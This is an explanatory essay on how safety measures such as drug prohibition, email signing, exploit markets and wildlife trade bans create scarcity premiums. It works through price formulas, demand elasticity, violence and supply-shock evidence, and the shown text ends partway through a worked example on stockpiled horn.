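# When Safety Measures Raise the Value of What They Suppress

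## What a scarcity premium is and when it counts as a failure

Email providers adopted a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) to stop spammers from forging senders' addresses. The sending server attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, and the receiving server checks it. The signature stays on the message, so a thief who breaks into a mailbox years later can prove to anyone that the contents are real. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) argued that this makes email breaches worse, because the proof helps a thief blackmail the victim or sell the messages.

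A *scarcity premium* is the part of a good's price that exists because a measure has made the good harder to supply, obtain or imitate. Economists know such premiums best from illegal drugs, but they can arise wherever a measure keeps people from getting a good they want. The measure is often, but not always, a *restriction*, meaning a rule or barrier that limits who may make, sell, hold or use the good. DKIM, for example, does not limit who may own or sell an email, and it adds value to stolen messages only because forgers cannot copy the signature.

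### Where the premium comes from

The most familiar source of a scarcity premium is the cost of breaking the law. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) identified three costs that prohibition adds to the price of a good: avoiding the police, losing goods to confiscation, and being punished if caught.

A hypothetical smuggler shows how these add up. Each unit costs $10 to supply legally and another $20 to hide and move in secret. The police stop one unit in five, and each seizure brings a penalty equivalent to losing $40. To deliver four units, the smuggler has to send five, which costs $150. One penalty brings the total to $190, or $47.50 per delivered unit. The scarcity premium is the $37.50 above the legal cost.

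In this model, smugglers compete until the price just covers their costs, so the premium goes toward concealment, losses and compensation for risk, and does not make them richer on average. Those who escape capture still do well, because tougher punishment raises the price for every seller but falls only on those caught. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) accept that, as a long-run average, part of a dealer's profit is compensation for the risk of prison and of injury by other criminals. They add that other forces can move prices for long enough to matter.

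A premium can also arise in four other ways. If a measure halts new supply of something that keeps for years, people who already own some can gain from the higher price without doing anything. A restriction may also make people want the good more than they did when anybody could have it. Other measures make a good technically harder to produce without banning it. When a software company removes flaws from its product, for example, an attack on that product takes more skill to write, and the people who can still write one may charge more for it.

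In the last route, as in the email case, a measure certifies the genuine item. *Perfecting Criminal Markets* (2012), an article in the Columbia Law Review, gives a stranger example. Legislators who punish the sale of fake cocaine reduce the buyer's risk of getting "bad product", and so improve the market for real cocaine. Buyers pay more because they have less reason to fear being cheated, even if the supplier's costs stay the same.

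### Elasticity and substitutes

The size of a premium and its effect on a trade depend on how buyers respond to higher prices. Supply is the amount sellers will offer at each price, and demand is the amount buyers will buy. When a measure makes supply more expensive, the price rises until enough buyers have cut back or dropped out for the two amounts to match again. The *price elasticity of demand* measures this response as the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. If the quantity falls by less than one per cent, demand is *inelastic*.

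If every filling station in a town raises its petrol price by 10 per cent, people still have to get to work, so they might buy only 3 per cent less, and the stations' total revenue would rise by nearly 7 per cent. If only one station raises its price by 10 per cent, half of its customers might drive across the road to another, and its revenue would fall by 45 per cent. The petrol across the road is a *substitute*, a good that buyers will accept in place of one that has become expensive or restricted. The availability of a substitute makes demand for one station's petrol very elastic, even though demand for petrol as a whole is inelastic.

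A forecast that dealers will grow rich on enforcement depends heavily on how inelastic demand is. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about minus one half, so a 10 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by 5 per cent. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of heroin markets that found the same rise cut use by about 9 per cent. Demand is inelastic by both estimates, but buyers' total spending rises by 4.5 per cent under the first and hardly changes under the second.

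### Four quantities to follow

Safety measures are often meant to raise the price of what they suppress. Judging whether a premium has done damage requires tracking four quantities: price, quantity traded, total spending (price times quantity) and harm.

Two invented cities, Easton and Weston, ban the same slimming pill. Before the ban, each city buys 10,000 packs a month at $20, and the pill puts 100 people a month in hospital. After the ban, the price doubles in both. Pharmacies in Easton sell a safe alternative, and most buyers switch to it. Weston has no such alternative, most buyers keep buying the pill, and rival sellers begin to fight over the trade.

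| Per month | Each city before the ban | Easton after | Weston after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a pack | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Packs sold | 10,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Total spending | $200,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| People in hospital because of the pill | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| People hurt in fights between sellers | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The premium is $20 a pack in both cities, so price alone does not show how differently the two bans have turned out. In Easton, harm has fallen by 70 per cent. In Weston, the ban has also reduced the quantity, and the pill itself hurts fewer people than it did, but the total number of people hurt each month has risen from 100 to 140.

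Total spending connects a premium to the new harm in Weston, because sellers fight over that money and use it to fight. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, argues that where demand for drugs is inelastic, higher prices finance the suppliers' side of the drug war. But higher spending does not automatically lead to more harm overall. If Weston's sellers had hurt ten people instead of sixty, the trade would still take in $120,000 a month more than before, but the city would be better off for the ban, with 90 people hurt instead of 100. It therefore makes sense to call a measure a failure only if total harm ends up higher than it would have been without the measure. Otherwise, any harm the premium causes is a drawback to weigh against what the measure achieves.

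It is hard to tell what a price would have been without a restriction, because prices also rise for unrelated reasons. Man and colleagues found that advertised prices of nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids, rose from early 2024 onward. They suggest that closer police attention may have raised sellers' risks, or that wider publicity may have brought in new buyers, but they call both explanations largely speculative. Only the first would make the increase a scarcity premium arising from sellers' costs.

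### How anyone learns an illegal price

All of this assumes that somebody knows the price. In *The Price of Cocaine, Heroin and Marijuana, 1981–1993*, Rhodes, Hyatt and Scheiman (1994) explain that prices are hard to learn in any illegal market because deals are secret, few sellers advertise, and hardly anyone surveys the trade on behalf of its dealers or buyers.

American researchers have relied on police data for drug prices. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps a database called STRIDE, which records drugs that officers and informants seize or buy undercover. Seizure records include the drug's weight and usually its purity, but only purchase records include a price. Officers buy where their investigations lead them, so the purchases are few and far from a random sample of the market. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) reported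 that 55 per cent of DEA field offices had recorded no purchases of five grams or less of cocaine base, the form that includes crack.

Horowitz went further in 2001. He compared the DEA's purchases of crack in Washington with those of the city's own police, found different prices and trends, and concluded that nobody should use the data to judge policy. In *Why the DEA STRIDE Data are Still Useful for Understanding Drug Markets*, Arkes, Pacula and colleagues (2008) replied that DEA agents tended to buy larger and purer amounts than the police did, closer to the wholesale level. Once they separated purchases of up to five grams from larger ones, the price gap between the agencies was no longer statistically significant, and the two price series had correlations of 0.68 for the small purchases and 0.89 for the large.

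The reply is convincing about trends but less so about levels. Among the small purchases, the DEA's estimated price was still higher, and with only 217 DEA purchases in that group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. But trends are mostly what one needs to tell whether a measure moved a price. As Arkes and colleagues point out, officers who always overpay by the same margin will still record a rise when prices rise.

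Users are another source of price data. *High stakes*, a study of how legal cannabis prices affect the illegal market, took its illegal prices from a website where anonymous visitors reported what they had paid and judged the quality themselves. Moeller, Munksgaard and Demant (2021), in *Illicit drug prices and quantity discounts*, cite a finding that police estimates were 10 to 20 per cent lower than the prices users reported.

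Court cases sometimes give much better evidence. When American prosecutors tried the head of a Utah group that sold counterfeit pills on AlphaBay, an online market for illegal goods, they put the sales records in evidence. Caulkins, Schicker and colleagues (2023) used these records in *A detailed study of a prominent dark web fentanyl trafficking organization* to recover the date, quantity and price of 5,589 sales worth a little over $2.8 million. These are *sale prices*, meaning amounts paid in documented deals. The record covers only about two-thirds of the group's completed AlphaBay sales and none of its face-to-face ones. It also omits the free pills that the group added to keep customers loyal, which lowered the true price per pill.

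*Offer prices*, the amounts that buyers or sellers advertise, are far more common, because researchers can collect them by the thousand from online drug markets. Man and colleagues had 10,749, but they warn that one cannot infer sales from them and that nobody had checked the purity of the goods. Offers are likely to run high because a bargain sells and disappears, while an overpriced item can stay listed for months and turn up in every count.

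Sellers who have run out of stock often keep a listing up at an absurdly high price that isn't meant to attract buyers. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) found 120 listings at $10,000 or more and treated them as such placeholders. The researchers could substitute a more realistic price for 83 of them, and those prices averaged about $141.

The gap between advertised prices and other evidence varies even within one country. Moeller and colleagues compared prices in Swedish online advertisements with police estimates. For a gram of cocaine, the police estimate was 893 kronor, between the estimates of 880 and 960 for the two websites. For a gram of herbal cannabis, the police estimate was 117 kronor, while those for the websites were about 169 and 176. Neither source adjusts for strength, so stronger cannabis online may explain some of that gap.

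The size of the deal can affect the price more than all of these differences. In the nitazene listings, the median price per gram was about $124 for a one-gram purchase and $16.50 for a one-kilogram purchase. Comparing the kilogram price before a measure with the single-gram price after it would show a sevenfold increase that the measure had not caused.

*Zero-day exploits* are working attacks on software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The best public evidence on how offers for them turn into sales is the email of Hacking Team, a company that sold surveillance software to governments. Somebody broke into the company in 2015 and published the email, which Tsyrklevich (2015) examined in *Hacking Team*. The company bought an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000 for $80,500, though the lower price may have excluded an optional component covered by the list price.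 It bargained a Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000 but apparently never bought it. Tsyrklevich notes that sellers have an incentive to state high prices and that many of the exploits on brokers' lists find no buyer.

The price in a signed contract can be misleading in the same way. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, stole exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts were worth up to $4 million, part of it for later support, and he received $1.3 million. A headline could accurately report either figure, but both are far below the losses that the court recognised. The security newsletter Zero Day reported that the judge later ordered Williams to pay a further $10 million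 to his former employer and its parent company. This brought his total restitution to $11.3 million, more than eight times what the broker had paid him.

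## How enforcement against drugs becomes price, revenue and violence

The smuggler in the earlier example, who had to charge $47.50 for a $10 good, was working through a formula. For a competitive market, Becker and colleagues give the price of an illegal good as

P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

Here c is the cost of supplying a unit legally, A is what the seller spends per unit on avoiding capture, p is the chance of capture, and F is the penalty per unit, with time in prison converted into money. The numerator is the expected cost of sending one unit, since the seller pays c and A every time but F only when caught. The denominator is the share of units that get through. Their ratio is the cost of a delivered unit, which is also its price.

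Suppose c and A are $1 each and F is $10. If the police seize one unit in ten, the price is (1 + 1 + 1)/0.9, or $3.33. If they seize one in five, it is (1 + 1 + 2)/0.8, or $5.00. Of the $4 premium at the higher risk, $1 pays for concealment, 50 cents for replacing confiscated goods and $2.50 for the risk of punishment. The example holds A fixed. In the full model, sellers choose how much to spend on concealment to minimize their total cost, including the risk, so the price rises a little less.

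At the lower risk, a seller makes $1.33 on each delivered unit and loses $12 when caught, counting the unit, the cost of hiding it and the penalty. Nine gains offset one loss. At the higher risk, the seller makes $3 on each delivered unit, so four gains offset one loss. Doubling the risk of capture has more than doubled the profit on each delivered unit. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) count the higher profits of dealers who escape capture as a harm in their own right, because these dealers become conspicuous role models for young people with few legitimate prospects.

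### How a smaller trade can take in more money

The rise from $3.33 to $5.00 is 50 per cent. If the elasticity of demand stays constant along the way, the new quantity is the old one multiplied by 1.5 to the power of the elasticity. For a market that starts at 100 units and $333 of spending, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold after the rise | Total spending after the rise | Change in spending |
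|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 82 | $408 | +22% |
| −0.9 | 69 | $347 | +4% |
| −1.5 | 54 | $272 | −18% |

In this model, suppliers' costs equal their revenue, so total spending on the drug also measures the resources used to supply it. When demand is inelastic, enforcement reduces consumption but draws more resources into the trade, a result Becker and colleagues call paradoxical.

Different harms follow different columns of the table. Caulkins and Reuter point out that overdoses, dependence and crimes committed while intoxicated depend on how much users consume. Corruption, thefts by users who need money and violence between dealers depend more on how much users spend. If each harm changed in proportion to consumption or spending, the same crackdown at an elasticity of −0.5 would cut overdoses by nearly a fifth and increase violence between dealers by somewhat more than a fifth, so a single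 number for "drug harm" would hide the difference.

It is unclear which row is right. Becker and colleagues use −0.5 but say that no reliable estimates exist, because good data on prices and quantities are so scarce. The middle row uses −0.9, the heroin figure quoted in the earlier section, and shows almost no extra revenue. Gallet's 2014 meta-analysis, *Can Price Get the Monkey off Our Back?*, pooled 462 estimates from 42 studies and found that elasticity varied by drug and by whether a study modelled the short run or the long run. Theory also suggests that demand for an addictive drug should become more elastic over time, because people who are already dependent cut back slowly, while a high price can keep others from ever starting. A price rise that increases the trade's revenue at first might therefore stop doing so after several years.

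### Why the authors would rather have a tax

A $4 tax on a legal drug that costs $1 to supply would also produce a price of $5 and, with the same demand, the same fall in consumption. But the treasury would receive the $4 that sellers under prohibition use up on hiding, lost goods and bearing punishment.

Chicago Booth applies the argument to the American drug market, which it took to be worth $60 billion a year. If enforcement accounts for $45 billion of that and the drug war imposes another $45 billion of costs on everyone else, the total cost of supplying drugs is $105 billion. With a tax that led to the same price, production would cost $15 billion and the government would collect $45 billion. Even if the government wasted all of that revenue, society would be $45 billion better off. The figures are illustrative, and the $45 billion of costs to everyone else is an assumption.

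Becker and colleagues also work out how harmful a drug must be before enforcement is worthwhile. At an elasticity of −0.5, removing one more unit from the market deprives a buyer of something worth about its price, P. It also raises sellers' combined revenue by about P, and because costs absorb that revenue, the trade consumes about P more in resources. Removing the unit is therefore a gain only if the harm it does to other people exceeds 2P, and the cost of policing raises that threshold further. If a tax could be collected at no cost, any harm to others would justify some tax, because production costs fall when output falls.

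Becker and colleagues argue that the state could deter sellers from evading a heavy tax by punishing untaxed sellers hard enough that they could not undercut the legal price. They say this would require policing far fewer people than full prohibition does. Their argument is weaker on demand. It assumes that legality itself would not make many more people want the drug, though they concede that the evidence is unclear. It also assumes one effective price for all users. In practice, a well-paid professional loses much more from an arrest than somebody with no job to lose, so legalisation at a constant money price would make drugs effectively cheaper for the professional.

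### How large the premium is

Reuter and Kleiman's "Risks and Prices" (1986), the first systematic attempt to connect enforcement with price, introduced the idea that drug prices include compensation for danger. Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safer places, and they applied the same reasoning to dealers. Caulkins and Reuter reproduce a breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990 along these lines. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 per cent of the price, and compensation for physical risk made up 33 per cent. Seized drugs and assets accounted for 8 to 11 per cent, importing the drug for 12 per cent, and the wholesale price in Colombia for 1 per cent.

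Almost all of the value that importing adds to cocaine is payment for risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, whereas a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the same journey. Physical risk, the largest item in the breakdown, has no term of its own in the formula, since F stands for punishment by the state. Much of the price buyers paid in 1990 compensated dealers for the danger they posed to one another. Caulkins and Reuter warn that the estimate comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the trade was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men.

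On this accounting, almost the whole price looks like a premium. The economist Miron thought such estimates far too high, because they attribute to prohibition the whole gap between what a farmer gets and what a user pays, and that gap is wide for legal goods too. In *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003), Miron calculated that retail cocaine cost 262 times as much as the coca leaf used to make it, and heroin 844 times as much as the opium. But a cup of hot chocolate in a Boston coffee bar cost 441 times as much as its cocoa beans, and an espresso between 126 and 148 times as much as its coffee. If legal drugs had the same markup as espresso, cocaine was selling at about twice its legal price and heroin at about six times.

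Miron's other method compared street prices with what laboratories and hospitals paid for legal cocaine and heroin. Pharmaceutical cocaine cost about as much as the street drug, but its only American manufacturer charged about 5.7 times the European price. Without that mark-up, illegal cocaine cost about four times as much as legal cocaine would. After the same adjustments, illegal heroin cost about nineteen times as much as legal heroin would. Miron's final estimates were two to four times for cocaine and six to nineteen times for heroin, well below earlier writers' estimates of 10 to 40 times for cocaine and hundreds of times for heroin.

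One reason the gap is smaller is that illegal sellers avoid some costs even as they bear others. They pay no tax, ignore safety and labour rules and buy no advertising, and Miron estimated that these costs make up about half the price of an ordinary legal product. This is a valid correction to the earlier work, but the espresso comparison is much harder to accept, because most of the price of an espresso pays for running the café rather than for the coffee. Measured against ground coffee from a grocery shop, the same cocaine would sell at 80 times its legal price. The heroin figure starts from a 25-milligram research sample priced at $4,680 a gram, which Miron divides by two large correction factors, one of them taken from the cocaine market.

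These estimates also matter for the tax proposal. Miron notes that alcohol and cigarette taxes have doubled or tripled prices without creating a black market. A tax of that size could replace most of the premium on cocaine, by his estimate, but it would fall far short of the premium on heroin.

Cannabis legalization has let economists observe the price premium from prohibition shrink. In American states that licensed sales, prices were high while only a few shops were open, then fell steeply as legal growers expanded. Even these lower prices include special taxes and the added cost of growing cannabis separately in each state, since federal law still forbids trade across state lines.

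### Five times the risk at a quarter of the price

Cocaine prices in the United States fell while sellers' risk of prison appears to have risen, the opposite of what the formula implies. Caulkins and Reuter consider it plausible that a seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, while the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, was only a quarter of what it had been. (Adjusting for purity means a $100 gram that is half cocaine counts as $200 per pure gram.) Most of the fall came in the 1980s, and prices dropped by about another 25 per cent between 2000 and 2007.

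Market growth can explain some of the early fall. If sales rise tenfold while police effort rises fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves, and p in the formula falls regardless of how many people are in prison. This explanation fails after 1988, because the estimated number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third by 2000 while imprisonment kept rising.

Some other cost must have fallen, and Caulkins and Reuter suggest that it may have been the other big item in the 1990 breakdown, dealers' compensation for the danger of being shot. Violent crime was falling across the country, and users and dealers were growing older. Caulkins and Reuter also describe how a mature drug trade becomes harder to disrupt. Dealers in a large market know more suppliers, so an arrest breaks fewer connections. People leaving prison with a drug conviction struggle to find other work, and some of them replace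 dealers who have just been locked up. Dealers also adjust to risk more slowly than is assumed in the model. Drug businesses almost never make an accounting loss, so longer sentences that should drive some of them out may take years to do so.

Time trends cannot show what the price would have been had the United States locked up fewer people. It might have fallen further. Studies with better designs have not strengthened the case for enforcement much. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the available studies and found that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, imprisonment or seizure raises them any further. The studies were few, their measures varied widely, and all had serious problems. A commentary on the review, IDPC's *Une preuve de plus sur l'inefficacité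 des interventions de réduction de l'offre* (2014), attributes these problems to poor price data and a lack of enforcement changes that are unrelated to the state of the market. Police often step up arrests because a drug is becoming cheap and popular, and that alone would make enforcement look useless.

The formula allows prohibition to have a large effect and extra prison a small one if most of the premium is in A. For example, dealers dilute and package drugs by hand because a machine that does this at a fraction of the cost would be dangerous to own. They also carry small stocks and post lookouts. A modest chance of a raid is enough to make dealers take all these precautions, and a higher chance adds little to the expense. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a modest level of enforcement may deliver most of the benefits of prohibition.

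They make an exception for new drugs. When few people sell or use a drug, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and a given number of police can put each dealer at high risk. In most models of drug epidemics, use only has to reach perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level before the spread sustains itself, so early pressure could matter a great deal. There is almost no direct evidence for this, partly because there are no prices to study when police prevent a market from forming.

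The effect of enforcement on price also depends on where in the supply chain it is applied. Suppose that better border control raises the import price of heroin from $50,000 to $75,000 a kilogram, while heroin sells on the street at the equivalent of $500,000. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, users pay 5 per cent more. If each dealer adds a percentage mark-up, because the risks of theft and robbery grow with the value of the goods, users pay 50 per cent more. Caulkins and Reuter consider it unresolved which model is right. Under either model, raising prices in the producing country seems to have little effect on users, since the price there is only 1 or 2 per cent of the retail price. Afghan opium prices have swung wildly, especially around the Taliban's bans, with little visible effect on the price of heroin in London.

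### Two sudden shortages

Sudden shortages provide better evidence than long trends because a price jump within weeks has fewer other possible explanations. In May 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that had supplied a large share of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, hospital records, treatment records and arrests before and after the shutdown. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

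A large enough cut in supply does reduce harm from use, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, and the effect did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen. With the price tripled, use would have had to fall by two-thirds to keep buyers' spending constant, and none of these indicators fell that far. Spending on methamphetamine therefore probably rose while the price was high, though without a visible crime wave.

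*Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2020) found that violence in Mexico rose when cocaine was scarce, unlike in the California case. In the second half of the 2000s, Colombia put more effort into intercepting cocaine and seized much more of it. Most of the cocaine moving through Mexico came from Colombia, so each large seizure left Mexican traffickers short of supply for reasons unrelated to conditions in any particular Mexican town. The paper compared seizures with killings in Mexico month by month. The rise in violence was largest in municipalities near the American border and in those where several cartels were present.

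They attribute the effect to price. Scarcity makes each remaining shipment and route more valuable, and traffickers cannot go to court to settle who owns them. Killings rose most where rivals were close at hand, which fits this account well. They estimate that the decline in supply from Colombia could explain 10 to 14 per cent of the increase in violence in Mexico between 2006 and 2009. This is a serious harm for one country to cause another by successfully reducing supply, but the estimate leaves at least 86 per cent of the increase to other causes and gives little indication of how many lives the reduction saved elsewhere.

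The contrast between the two cases suggests that higher revenue leads to violence when rivals are able to capture something valuable, such as a border crossing or a city. Enforcement can also cause violence in ways unrelated to price. Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, argues that destroying drug crops fails to bankrupt insurgents and often strengthens their bond with the farmers whose living it threatens.

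### Whether fentanyl became scarce

Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that a shortage may explain much of the decline. If this is right, scarcity saved far more lives than in the methamphetamine episode.

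Several kinds of evidence suggest that the supply of fentanyl fell. The average purity of fentanyl powder in DEA samples dropped from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent at the end of 2024. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the number of fentanyl seizures also fell by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* (Vangelov and Reuter) found that users on the main Reddit forum about the drug mentioned the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads before July 2023 and in 143 of 3,993 threads after it.

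The researchers looked at Canada to find the cause. Mexican groups smuggle finished fentanyl into the United States, whereas Canadian producers mostly make their own, but both have relied on chemicals from China. Deaths began falling in both countries at about the same time, which points to the chemicals rather than to anything at the Mexican border. China tightened its controls around then, following American pressure, but exactly what it did is poorly documented. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) described the paper as "a bit speculative", and Reuter told the reporter, "we thought we could make a case."

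A shortage of this kind may not raise the price of a bag, because dealers often dilute the drug and charge the same. If a gram of powder cost the same at 11 per cent purity as it had at 25 per cent, the fentanyl in it would cost about 2.3 times as much per gram.

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) retested the claim region by region and rejected it as a national explanation. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen while purity was rising. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the DEA's purity figure doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent, but the monthly death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. In the following year purity and deaths fell together everywhere, but many other things were changing after the pandemic. The raw correlation between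 overdose deaths and consumer price inflation was 0.63, well above the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported between deaths and purity, even though inflation does not directly cause overdoses.

In 2023 the DEA directed its testing towards seizures of more than 800 grams, which are purer than what users buy. This change in sampling may explain part of the peak in measured purity, and so part of the later fall.

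This objection is strong against the purity series but weaker against the claim of a shortage. A national average distorted by its sampling would fail to track regional deaths whether or not fentanyl had become scarce, and each period Dasgupta and colleagues tested covers only 12 or 15 months. The link between purity and deaths is easier to see in local measurements. In British Columbia, each additional percentage point of fentanyl in street samples was associated with 0.072 more deaths per 100,000 people, although the relationship varied a lot between districts and was slightly negative in some. Toronto fits less well, because deaths there peaked in late 2020 and early 2021 while purity stayed high until early 2024.

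Urine tests avoid the DEA's sampling problem because they measure what people have taken. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in December 2026, includes results from patients in treatment for drug use. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations in their urine fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South. In the West, they fell by 59 per cent up to the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268 per cent, to about 50 per cent above their starting level. Overdose deaths in several western states increased from late 2024.

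That pattern makes it hard to believe that the drop in exposure was only an artefact of police sampling. It cannot show why exposure dropped, since people who choose to take less also have less fentanyl in their urine. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder had already fallen from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. One model published in 2022, before anyone spoke of a drought, predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. Midgette and Reuter (2026) weighed five possible causes in *Exploring the Sources of the Decline in US Drug Overdoses*. They judged that neither of the two policy interventions they examined probably had a substantial effect, thought that two changes in the drug supply might have played a role, and could not quantify the purely epidemiological explanation.

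Fentanyl probably became weaker or scarcer in much of North America, and this probably prevented some deaths. We don't know how many, or how much China contributed. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how total spending changed, so we can't tell from this episode whether a fentanyl shortage enriches the sellers who still have some.

### Whether enforcement makes drugs stronger

The formula treats a drug as one uniform good, but sellers can choose what to ship. Police look for packages rather than doses, so sellers have a reason to ship stronger drugs, which fit more doses into each package. In 1986 the writer Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition": the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs.

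Using the earlier numbers, suppose a dose costs $1 to produce in either a weak or a strong form. A package holds one dose of the weak form or ten of the strong one. Hiding a package costs $1, and the penalty for a captured package is $10, whatever is inside. Without enforcement, both forms sell at $1 a dose. When the police catch one package in ten, the weak form costs $3.33 a dose and the strong one $1.33. When they catch one in five, the prices are $5.00 and $1.63. The weak form is now about three times as expensive, so buyers who care only about the effect will switch to the strong one.

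This depends on penalties that track a drug's weight more closely than its strength, as American federal penalties do. The same ten-year minimum sentence applies to one kilogram of a mixture containing heroin and to 400 grams of one containing fentanyl, although fentanyl is about 50 times as strong. The usual historical example is American Prohibition. Drinkers switched from beer to spirits, which are far easier to hide for the same amount of alcohol, and switched back after repeal.

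Enforcement alone cannot explain when fentanyl replaced heroin, though the switch looks like the same effect and easier smuggling must have been part of fentanyl's appeal. Tough enforcement against heroin had been in place since the 1980s, but fentanyl did not take over until after 2014. Fentanyl also needs no poppy fields and is cheap to make, so producers had reason to prefer it at any level of risk. Drugs can also become more concentrated without prohibition, as the extracts sold in licensed cannabis shops show.

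When enforcement causes a shortage, users tend to get a weaker drug. Methamphetamine purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent in 1995, and fentanyl powder appears to have become weaker after 2023. This can happen even when enforcement also encourages stronger drugs, because a smuggler gains by concentrating the drug before the border and a street dealer gains by diluting it afterwards. The strength of the drug that reaches users depends on both, and a dealer who misjudges the dilution of a very strong drug can kill people.

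The most recent American data show a shift to a stronger form of fentanyl in the West. According to the CDC, the share of fentanyl deaths there with evidence of powder at the scene rose by 74 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with evidence of counterfeit pills fell by 72 per cent. Powder is generally more potent than the pills. But the CDC does not attribute the change to enforcement, and the mix of powder and pills hardly changed in the other three regions, where the same federal laws and Chinese controls applied.

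Producers' responses to losing an ingredient are better evidence for the iron law. Petrova reports that Canadian laboratories found dealers replacing fentanyl during the shortage with chemical relatives, some of which can be stronger. Miron (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this kind of displacement a "waterbed effect", in which pressure in one place makes the market bulge in another. But pressure on the strongest form can also reduce deaths. Fortune reports that a University of Pittsburgh team concluded that Chinese rules on carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl about a hundred times as strong, were an important reason for the dip in American overdose deaths in 2018.

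## Bans on goods that can be stockpiled: wildlife, opium and firearms

Ivory, rhino horn, hardwood and dried opium keep for years. Governments usually announce in advance when a ban on trade in wild animals and plants will start, so people can buy before the ban and sell afterwards.

Suppose a kilogram of horn sells for $100, and governments announce that they will stop all exports in a year's time. Traders expect the price to reach $180 a year after that. Storage and interest cost them 10 per cent a year, so a kilogram bought for $100 today has to sell for $121 in two years to break even. Because they expect $180, traders keep buying until today's price reaches about $149, at which point they would only break even.

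The price therefore rises a year before horn becomes harder to supply. Hunters respond by killing more animals while they still can. After the deadline, people holding horn sell it gradually during the shortage. Most of the profit goes to those who already owned horn when the news broke. They gain $49 a kilogram at once, whereas somebody who buys at $149 expects only to cover the cost of waiting.

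A ban can be worthwhile despite the rush before it. Suppose hunters normally kill 100 animals a year, but kill 180 in the last legal year and 20 a year illegally after that. The total after two years is 200 with or without the ban, and from then on the ban saves animals. But the 80 extra deaths all come in the last legal year, and a population of a few hundred may not recover from them.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a treaty with 184 members, gives traders this kind of notice. Its Appendix I bans international commercial trade in species threatened with extinction, while Appendix II allows trade under permits in species that could become threatened. *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues, 2007) examined trade in species that members moved from Appendix II to Appendix I. A ban generally took effect 240 to 420 days after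 a country proposed it, and legal imports could rise sharply in that interval. Some of the extra trade may have come from dealers clearing old stock, which kills no additional animals. The researchers called for fieldwork on how the spikes affected wild populations.

News that a species is in trouble seems to have less effect without a deadline. Morton et al. compared trade in wild vertebrates before and after changes in their Red List category, which ranks extinction risk but does not restrict trade. Trade volumes rose after the change for only nine of the 432 species and fell for twelve.

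In 1980, Japanese importers of rhino horn knew they had until November, when Japan was due to join CITES. They imported 763 kilograms between January and August, close to the 1970s average of 806 kilograms a year, and stopped in September.

### How expecting extinction can cause it

A rush to buy is more dangerous when it can cause the scarcity that buyers expect. *Elephants* (Morcom and Kremer, 2000) models this for animals that nobody owns and that yield a storable good. In the model, people who expect ivory to become scarce pay more for it now. The higher price attracts more poachers, and their poaching can make ivory scarce.

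In a simplified version, a herd has 700 animals, each carrying one kilogram of horn. Buyers use 100 kilograms a year at any price up to $800 a kilogram and refuse to pay more. Hunting costs $300 a kilogram at the herd's present size and $400 for the last few animals, which are harder to find. Interest is 10 per cent a year, and storage is free.

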